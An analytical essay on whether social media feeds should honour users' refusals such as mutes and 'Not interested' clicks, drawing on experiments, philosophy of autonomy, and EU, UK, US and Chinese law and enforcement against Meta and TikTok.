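Endless scroll removes the points at which a person might stop, and notifications prompt them to come back. Both work without data on what the person likes. Personalisation uses such data to select content, so it can find the subjects that a particular person struggles to resist and show more of them after each lapse. An endless feed of random clips might also keep someone up late, but it would not show a recovering gambler more betting clips because they had watched one.

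There is evidence for each part of this mechanism. On TikTok, simulated accounts that had stopped pressing "Not interested" and watched videos on the refused topic sometimes got significantly more of them. Sky Betting's models treated the spending of RTM, a compulsive gambler, as a sign of a valuable customer. But simulated accounts cannot lose self-control, and RTM's case involved the gambling company's emails and offers.

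The best way to isolate the effect of personalisation is to change only the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* In late 2020, they replaced the ranked feeds of a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, though they could still scroll and receive notifications. The ranking therefore increases use, but this does not show that it weakens self-control, because people may have found the chronological feed less interesting.

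Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive if it makes them want to restrict that time. They call for more research on this distinction, which also matters in court now that a Los Angeles jury has found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms. Most of the other experiments they describe changed people's access, for instance by having them deactivate Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, so they cannot separate the effects of the feed's ranking from those of its other features.

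Anderson and Wood's work suggests that personalisation may matter less for many people. If most heavy use is a habit triggered by cues, then removing the cues should help whatever the feed contains. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that Anderson and Wood recommend reducing notifications in the settings and finding substitute activities. This would reduce people's time on the app, but it would not stop a subject they have refused from reappearing while they use it.

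Researchers could test both explanations by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would randomly assign people to a personalised or a chronological feed, keep scrolling and notifications the same, and ask everyone each morning how long they wanted to spend on the app and which subjects they wanted to avoid. If personalisation weakens self-control, people with the personalised feed should exceed their planned time by more, watch more on the subjects they wanted to avoid, and be willing to pay more for a limit they cannot lift in the moment.

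## Which preference should count: the argument about autonomy

People often watch things they say they don't want, as Kim and colleagues found with news, but measuring that gap cannot settle whether a feed should follow what people say or what they watch. That depends on what respect for autonomy requires, where autonomy means a person's capacity to live by decisions they recognise as their own. The best argument for honouring refusals is that the person, rather than the service, should decide when a refusal ends, whether or not the refusal was wise.

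Suppose a man mutes gambling content. Three weeks later a friend sends him a clip of someone winning a large bet, and he watches it to the end. Should his feed start showing him gambling again?

### Wanting not to want something

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), gives the classic account of this kind of conflict. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as watch a clip, a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain first-order desires. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

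He describes three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he gives in, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. All three take the drug, so a system that recorded only what they did could not be used to tell them apart.

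Applied to feeds, the argument has three premises:

1. People lose some freedom when a desire moves them that they do not want to be moved by.
2. A refusal is better evidence than viewing of which desires a person wants to be moved by.
3. A service that sets a refusal aside because of later viewing makes it harder for the person to act on the desires they endorse.

If all three are true, the service has a strong reason to follow the refusal when the two conflict.

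Whether the man who muted gambling could lose any freedom depends on why he muted it. If he is trying to stop betting, new clips feed a desire he is trying to overcome. If he was only bored with betting talk during football matches, more of it would irritate him but not make him less free.

His viewing doesn't reveal which of these is true, because watching is a poor guide to what people want on reflection, as Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves*. The man may have watched the clip only because a friend sent it. His mute could also express either a firm resolution or a bad mood. But either way, muting is an instruction about what the feed should show, unlike watching a clip. This is a stronger reason to honor the refusal than Frankfurt's theory provides, because the service does not have to guess at the man's deeper desires.

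The claim that more clips would make it harder for him to stop is empirical, and the tests with simulated accounts could not settle it.

Frankfurt's theory also has a gap. As Gary Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975), a second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Frankfurt had suggested that a decisive commitment settles the conflict, but Watson found this arbitrary. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt put more emphasis in his later articles on whether people identify wholeheartedly with what moves them.

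Watson instead separates what people want from what they value. Their values are the principles and aims they would state when calm and not deceiving themselves. He adds that a desire can affect a person's judgement while it lasts. Halfway through the clip, the man may sincerely think that an occasional bet is harmless, and the next day he may regret having thought so. This is a good reason to trust a calm refusal over later viewing. It does not apply to a refusal made in anger, and the service cannot tell which kind it has received.

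### When an override is also manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. It can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, for reasons they wouldn't endorse. An ad with a doctor's contact details on a health website is probably harmless, but it would be manipulative for a psychiatrist to target ads at people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst.

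If the man's feed fills with gambling after he watches one clip, it may well exploit a weakness. The influence is also partly hidden, because he may know that the feed learns from what he watches without realising that one clip could bring back a muted topic. Intention is harder to establish. A model may rank gambling clips highly because it predicts that he will watch them, though nobody at the company chose to target people who are trying to quit. If staff discovered that people who mute gambling are most easily tempted late on payday, and timed promotions for those hours, that would clearly be manipulation.

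Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject the requirement that the influence be hidden, because they think people can be manipulated even when they know how the influence works. Their view fits compulsive use better, since participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment understood their habits fairly well and still overused the apps. But a service can override a refusal without manipulating anyone, so the case for honouring refusals does not depend on proving manipulation.

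### The case for following behaviour

People change their minds, and few go back to a settings page to update their choices. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), was sure that more people quit smoking at New Year than on any other day, but he noted that people also relapse in January. Similarly, a user who mutes something on 1 January in the hope of changing a habit may have given up that hope by February. What they watch in March provides more recent and much more plentiful evidence of what they want.

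Refusals can also be careless or conflict with a person's values. Frankfurt accepts that people may form second-order volitions capriciously or deceive themselves about them. Watson describes people with a puritan upbringing who feel inhibited about sex but judge, on reflection, that sexual pleasure is worthwhile. If such a person mutes sexual content out of guilt, their viewing may reflect their values better than their refusal does.

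Behaviour can reveal things people have not yet recognised in themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. This might not have happened if she had specified in advance everything she wanted to see.

A large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues offers evidence that learning from behaviour benefits people. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus (the value people get from purchases beyond what they pay) than showing everyone the bestsellers first, though the gains were uneven.

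Rigid obedience also has drawbacks, since a mute on gambling could hide a documentary about betting companies or a video from a recovery group. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a "meta-preference", and warn that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who loves reality television and slightly wishes they didn't may be better off with plenty of it. Ashton and Franklin call this a guilty pleasure, and point out that having one does not imply wanting to lose it.

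These are good reasons not to treat every refusal as wise or permanent, but weaker reasons for letting what people watch cancel their refusals. In Brown's account, House had not refused anything, so her case supports showing people new subjects rather than bringing back ones they have rejected. Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with uniform ones, which leaves open whether a personalised ranking serves people better when it respects their refusals.

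The argument for counting behaviour as preference also depends on an assumption that behaviour cannot justify. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that observers cannot learn both what a person wants and how rational the person is just by watching what they do. The man's viewing is consistent with a rational person who likes gambling, but also with a person who wants to avoid gambling and has lapsed. A service that treats viewing as preference assumes the first explanation, and his mute is evidence against it.

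### Revocable, but not silently

A person who cancels a newspaper can subscribe again at any time, but the newsagent should not resume deliveries after seeing them read a copy in a café, and certainly not without telling them. Likewise, a service can let people withdraw a refusal whenever they like without withdrawing it for them. Trattner would apply this rule to pauses and removals, but would let a softer "show less" adapt to later behaviour. So the man's mute should stay in place after the clip. He can still find the documentary by searching for it, and he can lift the mute at any time, even if that is unwise.

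Someone who cares only about users' welfare might reply that the service should lift a mute whenever this is likely to leave the person better off. Let p be the probability that the man has changed his mind. Lifting the mute is better on average only if

p × cost of wrongly keeping it > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly lifting it

If wrongly lifting the mute would be nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, the service would have to be more than 90% sure that he had changed his mind. One clip from a friend is far too little evidence for that. For a refusal of cooking videos, the two mistakes might be equally harmful, so the service would only have to be more than 50% sure. A few weeks of watching cooking videos could then justify lifting the refusal on grounds of welfare.

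On grounds of autonomy, the service should still ask, because the decision belongs to the user. Brown suggests telling people what they often engage with and asking if they would like more of it. This uses the information in their behaviour and leaves the choice with them. But the service should not ask the man straight after a gambling clip, when his judgement is least reliable, or keep asking until he gives in.

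### When the feed has changed the preference

Suppose the service keeps showing the man a few gambling clips despite the mute. Over several months he stops minding them, begins to enjoy them, and then deliberately lifts the mute, revoking his refusal. He now resembles Frankfurt's willing addict. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made addicted, and concludes that the addict may still be fully responsible for taking the drug. Frankfurt's theory therefore does not explain what is wrong with how the man's preference changed.

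Ashton and Franklin's explanation is that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and that a system should respect those too. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would benefit from a recommender that gradually changed this taste. The man who muted gambling would have objected to a similar process. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticise methods that penalise a recommender for shifting preferences regardless of whether the user welcomes the shift. They suggest asking people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly treats meta-preferences as limits on how far a system may change a person.

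Asking in advance would require a service to predict how a recommendation will change a particular person, which is very difficult. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a service could change people's meta-preferences and then claim to respect them.

For refusals, a simpler test is whether the service respected the refusal while the person was changing their mind. If a man muted gambling clips, saw none in his feed, and returned to gambling through friends, the service didn't cause his change of mind. If it kept showing him the clips, it can't cite his change of mind as permission. It should still comply when he lifts the mute, since he is entitled to decide, but the clips it showed him before then still overrode his refusal.

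### Refusals meant to bind a later self

Schelling opens his essay with a passage from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

The man might likewise ask for a mute he cannot lift for 30 days. If he tries to lift it on day 12, the service has two deliberate instructions from the same person. Normally it should follow the later one. But here the man foresaw the later request and told the service to ignore it, which he did not do when he set an ordinary mute. There is demand for such controls, since most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used limits they could not lift at once.

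But Ulysses knew what the danger was, roughly how long it would last and what he would say under its influence. People who bind themselves for longer often know none of this. Someone who blocks everything about cancer for a year may be diagnosed with it during that year, and would then have better reasons to see the material than they had to block it. A binding refusal is therefore easiest to defend if the person chose it explicitly, for a short and fixed term. If cancelling it took a day, the person with the diagnosis could still get the information, and many cravings would pass before the block was lifted.

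### Whether a protective default overrides the user

A service might hide gambling from everyone unless they ask for it. This does not override a refusal, because it doesn't show anyone something they have refused. It may still be paternalistic, meaning it restricts people's choices for their own good.

Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation is harmful, because it damages the way a person decides, whatever the result. If hidden changes to a feed cured a man's betting habit, he would be better off but unable to explain his own behaviour. They do not object to nutrition labels, which help people think. They suspect that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it works without people noticing, but they accept that a large enough benefit could justify it.

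A feed has to rank posts before anyone has chosen a setting, so some default is unavoidable. Trattner adds that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. If the service announces a default filter that hides gambling, and adults can easily turn it off, there is little to object to. But if someone turns it off and the service secretly keeps hiding gambling, it disregards their choice just as it would if it ignored a mute.

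A company that enforces a mute the man set himself is not being paternalistic, even if he later wishes he could watch. It would be paternalistic if it muted gambling for him because it assumed his better self disapproves. Frankfurt's distinction explains why people's refusals matter, but it doesn't entitle a company to guess what they would refuse.

### Annoyance and loss of autonomy

If a muted topic reappears and the man swipes past it without another thought, the service has broken its promise and annoyed him. It has also taken away a little of his control over the feed, but he has still acted as he wanted to. The loss of autonomy is far more serious if the clips lead him to bet after he decided not to.

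The reason for a refusal affects what is at stake. In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor (1976) distinguishes weighing convenience, such as whether to have lunch before or after a swim, from judging that a desire is unworthy of the person one wants to be. Most people who refuse cooking videos are probably weighing convenience, while someone who mutes gambling may be judging the desire to gamble unworthy, though both may use the same button.

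Distress is a separate harm from loss of autonomy. The headstone ads upset the person who kept seeing them, but did not lead that person to act against their own wishes. The woman who took up intermittent fasting after a weight-loss quiz may have lost some autonomy if she did not endorse that decision on reflection.

Researchers can measure annoyance and distress by asking people soon after they see something they refused. To detect a loss of autonomy, they would have to compare what people do with what they had decided to do. They could randomly assign people who have muted gambling to a feed that excludes it or to one that treats the mute as only one signal among others, and record their plans and their bets. More betting in the second group would not be enough to show a loss of autonomy, because some people may have changed their minds, so the researchers would also have to ask some weeks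 later whether people stood by their bets.

Proving manipulation also requires evidence about the company. In 2017 an Australian newspaper published details of internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Susser and colleagues report that Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads, but did not deny that it could. To show manipulation as they define it, investigators would need evidence that someone had used such information to influence teenagers without their knowledge.

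## What the law requires and how it has been enforced

Most laws on feeds and advertising require companies to offer people a choice, but few specify how long the company must respect it. The strongest protection covers personal data. In Europe, people can object to a company using their data for direct marketing, and the company must stop until they decide otherwise. The strongest ruling on feeds came from a Dutch court, which ordered Meta to stop switching people back to a personalised feed after they had chosen another. None of the main laws in the European Union, the United States or China gives adults a clear right to keep a refused topic out of a feed permanently.

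| What a person can refuse | Rule | Whether the refusal must last |
|---|---|---|
| A profiled feed | EU Digital Services Act | The text requires a choice; a Dutch court held that the choice must last |
| A kind of recommended content, for minors | EU guidelines of 2025 | Yes, but the guidelines are voluntary |
| A kind of recommended content, for minors | UK children's codes | Feedback should affect later recommendations, for no fixed period |
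| Use of personal data for direct marketing | EU and UK data protection law | Yes |
| Sale or sharing of personal data | California privacy law | Yes, and the company must wait a year before asking again |
| Personalised recommendations | Chinese rules of 2022 | The service must stop at once; the rules set no period |

### Choosing a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, a version that does not use profiling. Under Article 27, platforms must explain how their recommenders work and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control they can easily reach from the feed. Article 25 prohibits interfaces,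 often called dark patterns, that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to choose freely.

None of these articles states how long a choice must last. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how long its users' choices lasted. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that users had trouble finding them and could not keep them on. If someone chose the chronological feed, the profiled feed returned when they came back from another part of the app or reopened it. Bits of Freedom also complained that people who switched got a different interface without some essential functions.

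The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that users choose a feed deliberately and do not deliberately undo that choice when they move between sections of an app. The court considered that making users choose repeatedly tires them out and infringes their autonomy, contrary to Articles 25 and 27. According to a summary on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the court held that a platform must keep a user's choice of feed until the user changes it. Trattner proposes the same rule for pauses and removals.

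The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choice persist and to make the option easy to reach from most parts of the two apps. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta argued that any order should expire after the Dutch election on 29 October, because the matter would no longer be urgent. It also argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to comply.

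Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that Meta asked for a delay until 31 January 2026 and that a judge gave it until 31 December 2025. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. Meta said it had found bugs and other technical problems.

On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because €5 million was too weak an incentive for a company as rich as Meta. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit in 100 days instead of 50. Before the hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, so the appeal turned mainly on urgency and penalties. But the court's *Judgment* (2026) records that Meta still disagrees with the finding and intends to contest it in full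 proceedings.

The appeal court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that the small downward arrow beside "For you" on Instagram did not make the other feeds easy enough to find. It found that people generally recognise the symbol as a menu. The court did not consider the complaint about missing functions because the group had attached no specific claim to it.

Staff at Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (26 August 2026), they concluded that Meta now seemed to be complying with every order, though they were still disputing whether it had done so on time. Checking was difficult because Meta often shows different users different versions of the same screen. A tester who saw the wrong version could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply.

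Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it could restore the old design. The order applies only in the Netherlands (Bits of Freedom, 2026), so users elsewhere in the EU have the same legal rights but no comparable ruling to enforce them.

Meta says such questions are for the European Commission and other regulators, not for courts in individual countries. Fabbri replies that people can enforce the DSA through national courts. Meta's concern about consistency is still fair, because 27 countries could end up with different requirements for the same app. The Commission could prevent this by issuing its own interpretation of Article 27, but as of July 2026 it had not done so. It had only sought outside experts to model, among other things, how often people use the controls.

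China's 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms are more direct. They require a service to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or switch off algorithmic recommendations altogether, and to stop as soon as a user does so. The service must also let users select or delete the tags it uses to describe them. This comes close to a right to remove an inferred interest, but the rules do not expressly prohibit a service from inferring the same interest again, as Facebook did after Joanna disabled her health interests.

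### American laws on minors' feeds, and free speech

New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict what they call addictive feeds for people under 18. Unless a parent agrees, a platform may not recommend content to minors based on information it has stored about them. Both laws make exceptions for explicit requests, so a platform could still act on a teenager's request to block a particular creator or see less of them, but it could not use watch time without a parent's consent. Because the parent decides, the laws do little for a teenager who dislikes these recommendations but whose parent has agreed to them.

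New York's law takes effect only after the state attorney general finalises rules that her office proposed in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta and Google among others, challenged California's law, arguing that selecting and ordering posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the restriction on feeds. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. NetChoice therefore could not defeat the restriction for every platform at once, but individual companies can still challenge it.

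In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it enforces its own standards about which posts to show. The court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. If platforms describe a feed as a neutral reflection of what each person wants, it therefore looks less like their own speech.

A law that required platforms to honour refusals might be easier to defend than one that bans a type of feed, because each user would decide what not to receive. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which let people order a company to stop sending them advertising they considered sexually provocative. The recipient alone decided what qualified, and the court held that the sender had no right to force unwanted material into someone's home. The comparison is imperfect, since people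 open a feed voluntarily and the platform can argue that arranging the feed is its own work. Still, courts have not previously interpreted the right to speak as a right to make a particular person keep listening.

### Refusing a kind of content

The DSA does not require platforms to act on a user's "Not interested" click, so regulators have to rely on two broader duties. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

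In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on complying with Article 28, which cover recommenders as well as matters such as private accounts by default (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). They recommend that minors' feedback on what they want to see should have swift, direct and lasting effects, and that minors should be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently. This is the most demanding standard for refusals that any EU institution has set, because a button whose effect fades after a week would not meet it.

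Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the guidelines are not legally binding. A company can try to protect minors in another way, but it takes a risk if it ignores the guidelines, because the Commission uses them when judging whether a platform has met its duty under Article 28. The guidelines also do not protect adults.

The UK has a similar arrangement under the Online Safety Act. The regulator, Ofcom, has issued codes on protecting children, which have applied since July 2025. One measure is for large services whose feeds pose a significant risk to children to let children give negative feedback on recommended content, and to use that feedback in choosing what they see next. A service can depart from the codes if it meets its legal duties in another way. The measure lets children influence a feed but doesn't give them a right to exclude a subject from it.

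Under the EU's risk duties, the European Commission has directly challenged how a feed treats refusals. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes", or long runs of similar videos. Its publication *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image among the subjects that can do harm when they recur endlessly.

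According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and other experts, and obtained internal company documents. They concluded that TikTok's own remedies do not work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while.

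This finding about the button is harsher than that of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a refused topic returned only in some runs, after the accounts had gone back to watching it. Both could be right if the Commission's tests included people or accounts that kept watching the unwanted subject. But the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot tell what "after a while" means or what baseline it used. TikTok, which can examine and challenge the evidence, called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control.

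Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. If a final decision required these changes, viewing time could no longer outweigh a user's refusal. Such a decision would be the closest thing in EU law to a duty to honour refusals of content, although it would bind only TikTok.

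The measures in TikTok's risk report make it hard for the company to show that its tools work. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the company measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which does not show whether the controls change what those people see. TikTok also supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on the videos it has removed. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes is software that spaces out similar videos that are within the rules, and removal figures do not show whether users still get a run of such videos on the same sad theme.

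TikTok may have better evidence that it has not published. Bloomberg reported that an internal review describes a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users would show how much the changes reduced exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation in August 2026.

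The Commission also wants to write the principle into law for children. Its proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, with supervised "mini accounts" from 13. Reports differ on how it would treat recommenders. Martin reports that officials told journalists platforms could not rely solely on engagement when recommending content to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a duty to stop using implicit signals for minors altogether. Under the weaker version, a platform could combine watch time with other signals and still let watch time outweigh a child's refusal. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to the proposal (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

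### Refusing personalised ads

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop. For most other uses covered by the right to object, a company may continue if it has compelling reasons, but this exception does not apply to marketing. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU.

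In 2022 the human rights campaigner Tanya O'Carroll relied on this right when she sued Meta in the High Court in London. She had noticed ads about babies and motherhood on Facebook in 2017, soon after learning that she was pregnant. Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing, because advertisers used them to reach groups of at least 100 people rather than individuals. The UK data protection regulator sided with O'Carroll. In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her.

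The settlement shows that Meta can honour such a refusal for one person. It set no precedent, so Meta can still contest the next person's objection. The company said it disagreed with her claims and that nobody can require a business to provide its service for free. Later that year it began offering British users a paid subscription without ads.

An objection under Article 21 requires a company to stop using a person's data for any direct marketing, so a woman cannot use it to refuse only pregnancy ads. An advertiser can still reach her with a pregnancy ad shown to everyone in the country. But a refused interest is less likely to return, because the company is no longer allowed to build a marketing profile in which it could reappear.

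Some ads are unlawful even if the user hasn't refused them, which protects people who never open their settings. Article 26 of the DSA bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 28 bars them from showing profiled ads to people they are reasonably certain are minors. These bans are harder to apply when an ad system learns from ordinary behaviour, since a company may argue that an interest in "fitness" or "parenting" is not health data.

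European regulators have also restricted behavioural advertising in general, meaning ads chosen on the basis of what people do. Meta needs a legal ground to use people's data in this way, and it first claimed that the processing was necessary to carry out its contract with users. After the Irish regulator rejected this in December 2022, Meta relied on its legitimate interests. Norway's regulator thought the infringement was continuing and took the matter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators. On 27 October 2023 the EDPB told the Irish regulator to ban Meta from using either ground in the European Economic Area.

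On 9 December 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the ban. The judges found that Facebook and Instagram could work without personalised ads, that Meta had not shown why less intrusive means would be insufficient, and that users could not reasonably expect their data to be processed for such ads without their consent (General Court of the European Union, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). They also rejected Meta's complaints that the EDPB had been biased and had not given it a proper hearing. Meta can appeal on points of law.

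If a company needs consent, silence counts as a refusal. This matters more than any opt-out button, because so few people use them. But this protection is limited. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to agree to personalised ads or to pay for a version without them. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025 under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act, because users had no free option that used less of their data. Meta then committed to offering one from January 2026. The General Court's ruling concerns the justifications Meta used in 2023, so it does not settle whether the newer choices are fair. In the UK, the RTM case showed that a user can also reverse an earlier refusal by later ticking a box.

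In California, by contrast, companies may sell or share an adult's data until that person opts out. After that, the company must wait at least 12 months before asking them to opt back in. This is one of the few rules anywhere that limits repeated requests after a refusal.

California has also penalised companies whose opt-outs did not work:

- The health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million in July 2025. The state attorney general alleged that it had kept sharing data with advertisers after people opted out, including titles of articles that suggested a reader had just received a serious diagnosis.
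- The clothing company Todd Snyder was fined about $345,000 in May 2025, after its opt-out tool had failed for 40 days. It had relied on an outside supplier, which the regulator did not accept as an excuse.
- Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in February 2026. The attorney general alleged that opting out on one device or streaming service did not always stop the sharing of data on others linked to the same account.

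In these cases, a working opt-out button was no defence if the company kept sharing the data. That is a useful precedent because in some of the 2022 tests, opting out in California made little difference to the exchange of data. But the sums are small for a company like Disney, and the right to opt out covers data that passes between companies, so a platform may still choose ads based on what someone does within its own app.

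### Features that encourage compulsive use

Regulators and courts have also begun to examine features that make it hard to stop using a platform. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA, citing endless scroll, which it said could put people on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists endless scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommenders.

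The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, introduce real screen-time breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions whether such findings are legal. The DSA does not list forbidden features, so the Commission has to derive these changes from a general duty to reduce risks. A company can reasonably complain that it could not have known from the text that endless scroll was unlawful. The Commission answers that the law makes platforms responsible for their effects on users and that a list of features would soon be out of date.

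None of these findings is final. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, which for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could exceed $11 billion if it met its reported sales target for 2025. But the November finding was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. The Dutch case produced a working change in about three months, with a penalty capped at €10 million. A precise court order with a deadline may help users sooner than a much larger fine years later.

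Two US juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. They awarded her $6 million in total and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its services for children and set penalties of $375 million. The companies rejected the verdicts.

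Neither jury had to decide whether a platform had ignored a refusal. The Los Angeles case concerned recommendations together with features such as autoplay and endless scroll, so the verdict does not show which of them caused harm. The case matters because US law largely protects platforms from claims about what their users post, and the plaintiff avoided that protection by suing over design. Someone who claimed that a platform had kept showing them a subject they had refused might try the same approach, but would still have to prove that the design caused the harm.

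The EU may soon write some of these requirements into consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would require companies to give users an effective way to turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scroll. It would also extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every company that sells to consumers online. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A design that unfairly keeps someone scrolling could therefore break the law even if they never buy anything.

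Online platforms are already banned from showing profiled ads to minors and from targeting ads using sensitive data. The proposal would extend both bans to other companies. The Commission's impact assessment had also favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Such a ban could have covered ads targeted at compulsive gamblers based on their spending, which is not in itself sensitive data.

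In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group EDRi, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence on refusals supports that criticism, because an off switch helps only people who find it, and many YouTube users did not know that "Not interested" existed. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

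## Designs meant to make a refusal last

Several platforms now let people describe in their own words what they want in their feeds, but most weigh these requests against users' behaviour, which can still override them. Meta comes closest to making a refusal last. When an Instagram user removes an interest, Meta stores that decision until the user changes it. Some removed interests still appear in people's feeds, though, and Meta has not published how many. Researchers have built stricter filters that hide unwanted items before people see them, but these also hide things people want.

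### What the platforms offer

Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users some of the interests Meta has inferred and lets them add or remove topics. It began with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*, 2026). Meta launched a Facebook version on 13 October 2026. Facebook users can add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Facebook may also ask people why they liked or disliked a post. Their answers could show whether someone who rejects a doctor's video objects to the doctor or to the illness discussed.

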